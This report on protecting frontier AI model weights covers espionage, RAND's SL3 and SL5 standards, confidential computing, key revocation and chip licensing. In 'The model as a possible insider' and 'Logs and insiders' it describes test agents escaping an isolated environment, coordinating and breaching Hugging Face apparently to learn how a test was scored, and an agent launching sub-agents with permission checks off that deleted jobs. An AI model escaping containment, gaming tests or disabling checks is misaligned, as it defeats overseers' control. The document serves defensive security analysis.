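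LLaMA's weights leaked because Meta had given them to many people, so the case is weak evidence of how hard it is to break into a guarded data centre. It does show that one recipient can make a model permanently public, which is a reason to worry about any arrangement where partners hold their own copies.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, and none of the 2026 incidents described here has been shown to involve weight theft. This is limited reassurance, because a careful thief would run the model in private and the victim might never notice. California's SB 53 might not require a developer that did notice to report the theft.

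Spying on AI companies does happen. In January 2026, an American court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology and giving it to China. In October 2026, the authorities charged an OpenAI employee under a federal recording law with trying to record audio through a device hidden behind a television in a company conference room. As his lawyer pointed out, prosecutors haven't accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, and the charge doesn't concern weights.

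AI companies had expected something like this. Mint reports that OpenAI warns its staff about strangers who offer money, listen in cafés or pretend to be romantically interested. One training scenario involves a spy who takes a child to a San Francisco playground to befriend an employee there. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. The head of one security consultancy told the Journal that for every person caught, half a dozen more are out there, but he sells threat assessments and gave no basis for the number.

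The techniques and design knowledge that make models better can leak through a microphone in a conference room, which can't capture a weights file of several terabytes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a follow-up to RAND's study, identifies 44 ways for this knowledge to leak, including casual conversations and conference talks. It concludes that the knowledge is far harder to contain than weights because it is spread across people, documents and code.

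Knowledge of training methods can be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learned two years' worth of such methods would therefore need only about an eighth of the computing power to reach the same performance. Unlike a thief with the weights, the rival would still have to spend time and money training a model, but could keep using that model even if the original were withdrawn.

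### The model as a possible insider

RAND's five classes describe human attackers. Since 2024, developers have also begun to give AI agents some of the access that employees have. An agent that writes code may hold passwords, run programs and work on the same network as valuable files. If it did something its developer hadn't authorised, it would already have access that an outside attacker would first need to gain.

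To copy itself out, an agent would have to get hold of its weights, move them, find computers powerful enough to run them and start the copy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, has tested models on individual steps like these in controlled settings. The best success rates rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years.

That is a fast rise, but completing all the tasks in a row is much harder than completing each one separately. If an escape took five steps and a model had an independent 60 percent chance of succeeding at each, it would complete all five about 8 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it would do so about 59 percent of the time. So the danger could grow quickly even if scores on the separate tasks improved only moderately. A real company should also be harder to escape from than a test environment, since it has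 staff and alarms. These tests measure whether a model can do the tasks when asked, not whether it would try them unprompted.

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is the best evidence about agents acting outside their permissions. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the test environment was meant to be highly isolated. Its only route out was an internal service for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research environment and gained full internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face and reached its production database.

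OpenAI first said that the models had been looking for secret information to cheat on the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the models seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. It also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

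The breach is strong evidence that a restricted network connection isn't enough to contain such models. OpenAI had allowed one narrow exit for a sensible reason, and the agents got through it. One expert told RAND that even classified networks, which are supposed to have no contact with the internet, make unintended contact about 300 times a year. Security staff usually find and fix these gaps, but hundreds of agents working at once are more likely than one spy to find a gap while it is open.

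The case also suggests that an agent can do something dangerous without planning to escape. These agents broke into another company, apparently to pass a test. An agent could similarly take a copy of some weights if having it would help finish a task.

Hugging Face said that the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. The first disclosures didn't mention weights leaving either company, but that doesn't establish that none did. An agent can get out of a test environment without taking its model's weights. The program that carries out its actions may reach the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers, where the model calculates each next step. The developer can then stop the agent by shutting down the model, even if the agent has broken into computers elsewhere. The developer could no longer do this if the agent copied the weights to one of those computers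 and ran the model there.

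## Storing weights and controlling who can reach them

An agent, a spy or a bribed engineer must reach the weights before copying them. A developer can make this harder by keeping few copies, limiting who can access each one and recording every use. These measures also help with withdrawal, because a developer that doesn't know where all its copies are can't be sure it has switched them all off.

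### A weights file from training to retirement

Copies of the weights exist before the model is finished. Machines often fail during a long training run, so the training program regularly saves the current weights in a file called a checkpoint and restarts from the latest one after a crash. A late checkpoint can be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model, and the developer may not yet have trained that version to refuse harmful requests. The controls therefore have to be ready before training starts. They include separating the training network from the company's other systems and restricting where the program can save files.

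RAND (2024) advised AI companies to keep every copy of their model weights on a small number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. A year later, Thiergart (2025) mentioned in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group working out how to protect AI systems from the most capable states. A laptop is about the worst place to keep weights, since people take it home and connect it to other networks.

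Encryption scrambles a stored file so that nobody can use it without a key. An intruder who takes over an account with access to the key doesn't need to break the encryption, so RAND pairs encryption with limits on access based on each person's role. Encryption may also weaken over time. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, American officials disclosed that the two companies had developed software that can break some encryption standards. The National Security Agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. Officials didn't consider the danger immediate or widespread, but a developer that loses an encrypted copy of its weights shouldn't assume the copy will stay unreadable.

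Researchers need to work with the weights, for example to train the model further or study how it reaches its answers. Most of them need the results of their experiments but don't need a copy of the weights. The developer can give them a narrow interface that runs experiments and returns the results but has no command for downloading the weights. Anything the interface doesn't allow, such as copying the weights to another site, can require approval by two people. The machines behind the interface should run only approved software, because a malicious program on them could read the weights directly.

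To serve customers, the developer has to load the weights onto many machines, some of which may belong to partners. A stolen customer credential shouldn't give anyone access to the weights. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. This may be Anthropic's account of the incident involving the Discord group. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post on the company's latest risk report, Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had reached the weights. Only Anthropic can check that, but it is consistent with how API keys work.

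Backups protect the developer against fire, mistakes and sabotage, but a thief needs only one copy. A backup should therefore have the same protection as the main copy, with its encryption key stored separately.

A retired model is easier to protect than one in use because nobody needs it every day. The developer can take it off the servers, cancel everyone's permissions and keep the file on a machine with no network connection. Anthropic will need an arrangement like this for the models it has promised to preserve. A developer that deletes a model instead must also find its old checkpoints, which are easy to miss.

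### Logs and insiders

Records of who used the weights matter at every stage because they may be the only way to find out that someone has copied the weights. An incident at Anthropic shows what can happen without them. An employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many other jobs on the cluster.

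Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the damage, as rud.is explains. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. If an agent with the same freedom had copied a file, the jobs would have kept running and perhaps nobody would have looked.

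Someone also has to read the logs. Anthropic's automated monitors examine every response from some common agent tools, but only about 0.02 percent of the least closely watched internal traffic. After a second filter, about 50 cases a week reach human reviewers. This sampling may catch behavior that a model repeats thousands of times, but it is much less likely to catch a single theft. Weights therefore need alarms that check every attempt to read them.

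Requiring approval from two people addresses a different weakness, which is that a trusted employee may misuse their access. It fails if the two collude or if the second person approves every request without checking it, so developers also vet their staff. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own models. This makes sense because a server that requires two people's approval to release a file can also block an AI agent acting alone.

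### RAND's framework for SL3

RAND's 2024 study described Security Level 3 (SL3) mainly by the attackers it should stop. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which RAND published on 25 August 2026, provides a standard set of 262 security controls for protecting weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them gradually over six to 12 months.

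RAND adapted these controls from SP 800-53, the standards agency NIST's large catalogue of security measures. Many organisations with strict security already use the catalogue, so their staff and auditors know how to read it. Its entries are general, with blanks that each organisation fills in to suit what it is protecting.

The entry on dual authorisation, for example, requires two people to approve certain commands but leaves the organisation to choose the commands. An AI company might require it for copying the weights, changing who can read them and exporting the key. The catalogue suggests rotating the pairs of approvers to make collusion harder. It also warns organisations to plan for emergencies in which someone has to act at once. This matters for an AI company because a rule that prevents an engineer from copying a model on her own could also prevent her from shutting it down.

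The entry on approved software requires a machine to run only programs on a list. An intruder then can't simply install his own copying tool, although he may still misuse a listed program. Another entry requires an organisation to prevent unauthorised copying and to test regularly whether it has succeeded. A developer could do this by hiring hackers to try to get a dummy file as large as its weights out of the building or over the network.

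The catalogue also has an entry on insider threats, which calls for security, legal and personnel staff to combine what they know. It notes that some kinds of insider crime often follow visible trouble at work, such as repeated conflicts with colleagues. Using personnel files to look for such signs can easily become intrusive, so the catalogue calls for lawyers and privacy officials to take part.

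RAND's timetable looks demanding but not unrealistic. A company starting from nothing would have to add between 22 and 44 controls a month, but any large AI company will already have many of them. A company that reaches SL3 by meeting all 262 controls could also fall below it later, for example when it starts using a new data centre. Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing power from different providers, some with weaker security than others.

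### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force is planning for a much stronger attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an operation with the strength of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge. The attackers have several years, a budget of up to $1 billion and the help of a state's spies and infrastructure. The document is a preliminary draft from March 2026 and concentrates on measures that a company has to plan years ahead. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but they and their employers don't necessarily endorse all of it.

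The draft describes two main barriers. The outer one surrounds the whole SL5 network, where the company develops, trains and internally uses its most dangerous models. This network has no connection to any outside network. It contains one or more *weight enclaves*, which the inner barrier isolates from the rest of the network. The enclaves hold the weights and the few systems that must read them directly. Researchers work mostly outside the enclaves and send requests to the systems inside.

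The draft requires each enclave to be in a single physical facility. A company may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network. Hardware must limit how much data can leave each enclave, and anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Machines inside an enclave run only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed. The draft also bans interactive coding there, so nobody can type commands and watch the model respond, as researchers often do now.

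The building requirements come mostly from American standards for rooms that hold classified information. The walls, floors and ceilings of the protected areas form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Staff enter through a space between two interlocking doors, which keeps a stranger from slipping in behind them. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. The racks that hold the chips must weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, so that a receiver outside can't pick up what the chips are doing.

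Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and people at the top two levels and their referees are also interviewed. The company rechecks its weight custodians, the most sensitive group, every 13 months. Only custodians may enter a protected area without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. At least one custodian must take part in approving any operation on the weights.

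### What SL5 would make difficult

Companies increasingly want to train one model in several data centres at once, because a single site may not have enough power or chips. The sites exchange updates to keep their copies of the model the same. These updates can be about as large as the weights, and ordinary training exchanges them many thousands of times. A link fast enough for the updates is also fast enough to carry the weights out, so this kind of training is incompatible with a strict limit on outbound data.

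Thiergart and colleagues admit that their rules may make training across sites infeasible. They offer one speculative way around this, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The sites would exchange updates on physical drives once a day over a 90-day run. Nobody has shown that a frontier model trained this way would be as good. They also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough, even against a state. If so, a later version might relax the rule.

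Serving customers would be harder still. Today a company can answer millions of people quickly by putting copies of a model in many data centres. A model inside the SL5 network can't receive requests over the internet, because the network has no outside connections. A company could still use the model internally and sell a less dangerous one. The draft is mainly for companies that are close to automating AI research, and it assumes that by then more of the best models' value will come from internal research than from customers. That may be right, but companies that depend on customers today would first have to give up a lot of income.

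Even internal use at many sites would be expensive, because every site with an enclave would need its own shielded racks, secure building and custodians. If the protected area needs people inside around the clock, keeping two there takes at least nine employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and illness.

Research would also slow down. Suppose a scientist who studies a model's internals normally tries 20 small changes to her code in a day. If testing and signing each version took half a day, she could try two. She could do some of the early work on a less dangerous model outside the enclave, where the draft allows quick experiments with code that hasn't been through full human review. But some effects appear only in the most capable model, which is often the one safety researchers most need to study.

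### What developers report

Anthropic protects its weights under its ASL-3 standard, and thezvi expects these protections to keep applying across the company's models. rud.is reports that ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown software flaws. RAND's similarly named SL3 is a different standard that is supposed to cover insider threats, so a company could meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

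Anthropic lists ten controls for its weights. The table compares most of them with the SL5 draft. The middle column comes entirely from Anthropic's own reports.

| Area | Anthropic's controls | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Separate network segments and a cap on outgoing data | No outside connections, with further isolation and a cap for each enclave |
| Software | Only programs on an approved list | Only tested and signed code in an enclave, with no interactive coding |
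| Approval | Two people for access to weights | Two people, at least one of them a custodian |
| Signing in | Hardware keys, authorised devices and a new sign-in every hour for powerful cloud accounts | AI chips that also prove their identity to one another |
| Location | Approved cloud storage locations and refusal of powerful commands from unapproved networks | One secure building for each enclave |
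| Monitoring | Central monitoring that looks for unusual activity | Closer monitoring for more sensitive jobs |

The two lists share many ideas, but the SL5 draft takes most of them much further. Hourly sign-ins, for instance, limit how long a thief can use a session stolen from an administrator's computer. They don't help much if the thief controls the computer for a week, because he can use each new session the administrator opens.

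Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. This is understandable, since a public list of weaknesses would help attackers, but it means outsiders can't tell which controls work well. For example, a cap on outgoing data would look the same on the list whether it applied to every machine with the weights or had a large exception for one important partner.

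OpenAI's practices are known mostly through the press. Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims* cites a 2025 Financial Times report that the company kept important technology on offline computers and controlled office entry with fingerprint scans. OpenAI also blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them, a rule that Babel's *FT* connects specifically to protecting weights. For sensitive projects, the company limited knowledge to a small group. Staff developing its o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the model in a shared office.

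These measures are sensible, though the last one protects ideas more than files. The connection rule didn't keep OpenAI's agents off the internet before they broke into Hugging Face. The rule may protect the weights better than it protected the test environment, but the breach is a reason not to take the written policy as proof that the weights are secure.

### Estimates from outside the companies

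In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought that a few might have started on parts of SL4 and that some were much further behind. This was her informal impression from working with the companies, which don't publish their levels.

A Financial Times report in December 2026 suggested that the leaders hadn't got much further. Citing two people familiar with the matter, it placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters couldn't verify this. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the Financial Times on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", far below what they would need against China.

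Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It thinks no frontier developer yet has good enough protection against the attackers that ASL-3 leaves out. It told the newspaper that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that solving the problem requires continued cooperation with governments.

These estimates are rough, and a single number can be misleading because a company may be strong in one area and weak in another. But if they are about right, a lack of ideas isn't the main thing that has held companies back. In 2024, RAND judged its most urgent recommendations feasible within a year, although companies hadn't yet widely adopted any of them. Two and a half years later, two of the richest developers apparently still hadn't clearly reached SL3. In that time, their models became much more valuable to thieves and the developers had to secure far more computing power, but they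 also had much more money to spend on security.

An independent audit could provide better evidence than these impressions. No frontier developer seems to have published one that covers its weight security. An auditor could examine the redacted details in private, try to steal a dummy file and publish only whether the company met the standard. RAND has studied how other dangerous or sensitive industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, get companies to follow security standards. The SL3 framework would make such audits easier by giving the auditor a fixed list to check. Gupta reports that Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

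### Whether SL5 is attainable, and whether to wait for it

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could reach SL5 with existing methods, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies can already use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the most important components behave as specified.

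This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency services and trial projects. They would have limited connections, fixed software and very few visitors. A finished model that serves a narrow set of users can run under these limits, but a company that rewrites its training code every day can't work within them. RAND also recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes, so its claim that the facilities would stop a leading state is still a prediction.

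The SL5 draft is more cautious. It describes security that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest operations, and it lists several problems it doesn't solve. Nobody can reliably detect malicious material that a sophisticated attacker has planted in training data. Today's AI chips lack some of the protections the draft requires. A private company can't check applicants against secret intelligence files, so it may never find out that a foreign agency recruited one of them years ago.

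Government help might solve the vetting problem but create others. Thiergart argued that American security clearances take too long for AI companies, which also employ many foreign technical staff whom they couldn't easily replace. She thought the strict separation of information in government programmes would reduce productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Rosen likewise expects stronger protections to slow the development of models. Nobody has published a good measurement of this slowdown, so companies can easily overstate it and security experts can easily understate it.

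None of this is a good reason to put off SL3. A company that waited because SL3 can't stop China would also leave its weights open to criminals and disgruntled employees. Much of the work would also count towards SL5, which requires the same lists of copies and two-person approval.

It is harder to say whether a company should delay a very dangerous model until the company's security reaches SL5. The best argument for delay is that once someone has taken a copy, perhaps during training, neither improving security nor withdrawing the model can recover it.

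The main argument against delay is that if a rival trains an equally dangerous model with worse security, spies can steal that one. Anthropic makes a similar case against pausing alone. The argument also supports a minimum security standard for all developers. Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry, including protection against insiders as senior as the chief executive, but thezvi points out that it hasn't committed to meeting that standard if others don't.

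A delay seems justified for a model whose theft could cause mass deaths, and excessive for one that is hardly more dangerous than a model anyone can download. For the many models that will fall between these extremes, a company could train at a single site, keep the weights out of partners' data centres and use the strongest version only internally until its security improved. The company would lose revenue and some computing power, but it could continue its research.

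The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They can do so only if they have already built suitable facilities and persuaded chipmakers to add the necessary features, which takes years. A company therefore has to start paying for SL5 before it knows whether its next model will need it.

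## Encrypting weights in use and revoking the keys

Encrypting a stored file protects the weights only until someone runs the model. To answer a prompt, a processor multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the text, and it needs the decrypted weights to do so. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they are too immature for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). The decrypted weights must therefore be in the computer's memory. They usually stay there while the model is in service, possibly through millions of requests.

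A developer decides who can read the memory holding the model's weights when the model runs on its own servers. On a partner's cloud, the partner's administrators control the software that runs the machines, and so does an intruder who takes over an administrator's account. The problem is worse when a bank or hospital runs the model in its own building, because the customer also owns the hardware and can examine it indefinitely.

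### How a machine gets the key

*Confidential computing* uses processor features to create a protected area of memory that even the machine's operating system can't read. Ordinary debugging tools don't work inside it. The hardware can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of which software is running there.

Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic describe how a developer could use these features to run a model on somebody else's computer:

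1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the partner, who can keep it in ordinary storage.
2. The partner's machine sets up the protected area and loads an agreed program for running the model. The hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the program, which would change if anyone altered the code.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, a public one that locks messages and a private one that unlocks them. The hardware signs an attestation containing the fingerprint and the public key.
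4. A key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved programs. If everything matches, it locks the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The program unlocks that key and decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

The temporary keys are needed because all these messages pass through the partner's machine. Someone who copied the key service's reply couldn't decrypt it, because the private key never leaves the protected area.

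Large models run mostly on GPUs, the specialised chips that do the calculations, so the protection has to cover them as well as the main processor. Recent NVIDIA GPUs exchange data with the main processor over an encrypted connection and block outside access to their memory.

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. An approved program with a bug could still leak the weights, and an attacker who got into the computers that build the program could hide malicious code in it before anyone approved the fingerprint. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that the developer and the cloud company each be able to inspect the source code, compile it independently, and check that the result matches the program in use.

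### Refusing the next key

The same arrangement lets the developer withdraw a model from computers it doesn't own. The developer tells the key service to stop approving a program, a site or a customer, and any affected machine that starts up afterwards has only an encrypted file.

But a machine already running the model has the decrypted weights in memory, so refusing to issue another key wouldn't stop it. A cooperative partner could turn the machine off, but a customer who disagreed with the withdrawal could keep it running for months.

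The developer could fix this by putting a lease into the agreed program. The program would request fresh permission at regular intervals and erase the weights if none arrived. The customer couldn't remove this check, because altering the program would change its fingerprint, and the key service would then refuse to release the key.

With a 24-hour lease, a machine would stop at most 24 hours after the developer stopped renewing leases, or after about 12 hours on average if renewals were spread evenly over the day. A one-hour lease would make withdrawal much faster, but a key service outage of more than an hour could shut down every customer. The program would also need a clock that the customer can't slow down. The developer could avoid this by leasing a number of answers, say 10,000, instead of a period of time. Restarting the machine wouldn't give the customer another 10,000, because the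 restarted program would need a new key.

| State of the copy | After the developer refuses further keys |
|---|---|
| Encrypted file in storage | Nobody can read it without getting the key some other way |
| Machine that restarts | It can't load the weights |
| Machine already running, no lease | It continues until someone stops it |
| Machine already running, with a lease | It continues until the lease runs out |
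| Decrypted copy outside the protected area | It keeps working |

The key service becomes an obvious target, because anyone who can edit its list of approved programs can add their own program and in effect decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a developer uses its cloud provider's key service, an attacker with the developer's administrator account could do this with one simple edit. The developer can instead run a key service on its own machines, but then it has to build and secure that service.

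For models that need RAND's two highest security levels, the key should be created and kept inside the protected area. This makes theft harder but complicates withdrawal. If the key service runs inside a protected area at the partner's site, the developer can't withdraw the model just by switching off a server in its own building. Before delivering the model, it would have to build in a way for that service to withhold the key.

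Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when a machine has to decrypt the weights. This gives attackers less time to misuse the service. It might also simplify an emergency withdrawal, since the developer could stop new copies from starting by leaving the service disconnected.

Developers need to revoke old software even if they never withdraw a model. If someone discovers a flaw in last year's program, an attacker could start that program, obtain a genuine attestation, receive the key and use the flaw to steal the weights. The developer can prevent this by removing that program's fingerprint from the list as soon as it learns of the flaw.

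Encrypting weights in use can also make monitoring harder. In the design that NVIDIA publishes for running proprietary models on customers' premises, the developer doesn't see the prompts or the answers. That privacy is a selling point for a hospital, but a developer that can't see misuse may not know that it should refuse the next key. The developer could put a classifier inside the agreed program, where the customer couldn't remove it, and have the program report only serious alerts. Customers would have to accept that some information about their use leaves their premises.

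### What companies offer

NVIDIA compares three ways of supplying a model. A hosted service protects the developer's weights, open weights protect the customer's data, and confidential computing is meant to protect both. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the developer sets the conditions for releasing the key that decrypts the weights, but a separate authority may apply them. In that case, the developer's power to withdraw the model depends on the authority promptly following the developer's instructions.

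Some of this technology is already on sale. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* announce general availability of a related design for its H100 and H200 chips. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says Dell and SpaceXAI use the technology on newer Blackwell chips to protect model weights in customers' own data centres. The developer Cohere sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says the service keeps the cloud operator from reading the memory of the machine that runs the model.

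These descriptions come from the sellers, so they are good evidence that the products exist but weak evidence of how well they would resist a serious attacker. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces a research paper on protecting the company's weights and users' data, but it does not claim that every copy of Claude runs this way. No developer seems to have publicly reported withdrawing a model by refusing to release its keys.

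### How much it slows a model down

Encryption slows a model, so a company needs more chips to serve the same customers. Halving the speed would double the number of chips needed, but the measured slowdown is much smaller, though it varies a lot.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two fairly small models on a single H100 with and without protection. Protection reduced the smaller model's output from about 1,459 tokens (pieces of text) per second to 1,239, a loss of 15 percent, and the larger model's from 994 to 820, a loss of 17 percent. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide by the slower speed. Users also waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first token of an answer. The larger model reached capacity at about 32 simultaneous requests with protection, compared with about 40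 without it.

Better software can remove much of the slowdown from confidential computing. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a 34 to 39 percent loss of speed when they ran a model on one chip with standard software. With well-configured software, a much larger model lost about 1.5 percent of its speed on four chips and about 3 percent on eight.

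The large loss on one chip occurred because, with protection on, the GPU had to wait while the main processor collected each new piece of text. Without protection, the GPU starts on the next piece in the meantime. A software change that let the GPU keep working removed nearly all of the loss. In a test with different software, the delay came from sending instructions to the GPU. Protection added about 12 microseconds to each instruction, and the software sent about 185 instructions per text-generation step, so each step took more than two milliseconds longer. In a simplified test, protection made a step take 2.4 times as long when the main processor sent the instructions separately, but only 4 percent longer when it sent them as one bundle.

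Some slowdowns are harder to remove. When several GPUs share a model, they have to encrypt the data they exchange, which slowed training on eight chips by 10 to 13 percent. Loading the weights is also much slower. In one test, data reached the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6, so filling a chip with 150 gigabytes of weights would take about 43 seconds instead of three. The delay matters little for a machine that starts once a month, but it is a good reason to design a lease that doesn't reload the weights at every renewal.

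Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that probably benefits from a low figure, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine, which makes their results more credible. The two studies used different chips, models and software, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much the technology improved. Neither study tested whether the protection works, and Wang and colleagues ran theirs without Secure Boot, which checks the software a machine starts with.

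### What physical access can defeat

NVIDIA says its design doesn't protect against physical attacks or side channels, which are leaks through things like timing and power use. Cohere's *Security Model* also lists side channels and attacks that need deep physical access among the remaining risks. These exclusions are common, and they matter most for models on customers' premises, where the customer may be the attacker and controls physical access to the hardware.

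In 2025, several academic teams showed that such attacks are practical by defeating memory protections on Intel and AMD processors, using physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment. In one attack, TEE.fail, researchers recovered keys that the hardware uses to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one.

A forged attestation would defeat withdrawal as well as secrecy. The key service would accept the attestation as valid and send the key. The attacker could then decrypt the weights in ordinary memory and copy them, and withholding later keys wouldn't disable that copy. Replacing the compromised signing keys would protect future deliveries but wouldn't recover the copied weights.

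A secure GPU doesn't fully protect model weights if it relies on the main processor. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the main processor's protected area. They want future AI chips to control their own memory, resist physical tampering, and stop attackers from extracting weights by combining permitted, individually harmless operations. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, doesn't require trusting the main processor.

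Outsiders can't easily judge how strong the current protections are. For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to piece together from scattered sources how NVIDIA's system works, because the company hasn't published full specifications. Secrecy may slow some attackers, but it also slows researchers who would report flaws.

Confidential computing still makes theft harder for a remote intruder or a cloud administrator who never touches the hardware. In a guarded data centre, a physical attacker would first have to get past guards, cameras and locks. A developer should therefore be much more willing to send protected weights to a well-guarded partner than to a customer it cannot inspect.

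### CloakLM and the memory of the GPU

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, June 2026) describes a weakness inside the GPU. It reports that NVIDIA's confidential mode controls who may read the GPU's main memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Asad and Grunseid, however, describe the weights as encrypted in GPU memory too. Jain and colleagues are probably right, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe unencrypted data in the chip's private memory, and Asad and Grunseid took the security as given.

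Jain and colleagues consider attackers who can't get into the software that runs the model but can reach the hardware around it. Such an attacker might control another machine in the same data centre, a GPU on the same internal network or a device attached to the server. Standard software stores the weights in long, orderly blocks, so even a raw, unlabelled copy of the memory can be enough to rebuild the model.

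CloakLM is designed to make a model's weights harder to copy. It loads the model's layers in a random order, scatters the weights across the GPU's memory and fills the connection to the GPU with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it. The program that runs the model keeps a map of the weights, so it can still find them.

In about eight hours, the researchers rebuilt pieces of a model of up to 11 gigabytes from raw memory without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes with it. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. CloakLM didn't measurably slow the model's answers, but it added about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte to loading time.

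These are good results for a change of about 300 lines of code, but the tests were limited. Jain and colleagues used models with 8 to 30 billion weights on L40S GPUs, and they didn't report breaking into a GPU in confidential mode. They simulated one of the two attacks in software and tested it on a small image network rather than a language model. Their method for rebuilding the weights relied on the orderly layout that CloakLM removes. A more patient attacker, or one with a better method, might still succeed, and Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not impossible.

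CloakLM also assumes that the main computer and its software are trustworthy. It would therefore help more on a partner's cloud than on the premises of a customer who controls all the equipment. It adds no way to withdraw a model, because a thief who eventually puts the pieces in order has a working copy that runs without a revocable key.

### Chips that need a licence

A more ambitious proposal is to build the lease into the chip. The chip would send a random number to a licensing body, which would sign it and send it back as a licence. After checking the signature, the chip would work for a set time or number of calculations before needing a new one. The random number would prevent the owner from reusing an old licence.

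If a thief ran stolen weights on licensed chips, the licensing body could stop the chips. This would work even if the thief had a fully decrypted copy, which can't be stopped by refusing the model's key. The licensing body would first have to find out which chips the thief was using, and older chips without the licensing feature would keep working.

Parts of such a system already exist. Software can check a chip's identity remotely, and before using an NVIDIA H100 for confidential work, it is supposed to check that the chip's approval for such work hasn't been revoked. A key service that makes this check would not give keys to a revoked chip, but the chip could still do ordinary work.

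*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a stronger proposal called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). It would attach a secure processor to an AI chip to control what the chip may do, such as which other chips it can connect to. An enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The paper estimates that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. No major AI chip on the market is publicly known to need regular permission to keep running.

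The hardware would have to resist the same kind of attacker as confidential computing does, and for longer, because owners would have the chips for years. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the private key from a chip that reports its location could fake that location. Theft of the licensing body's signing key would be worse, because the thief could issue licences to every chip that accepted that key.

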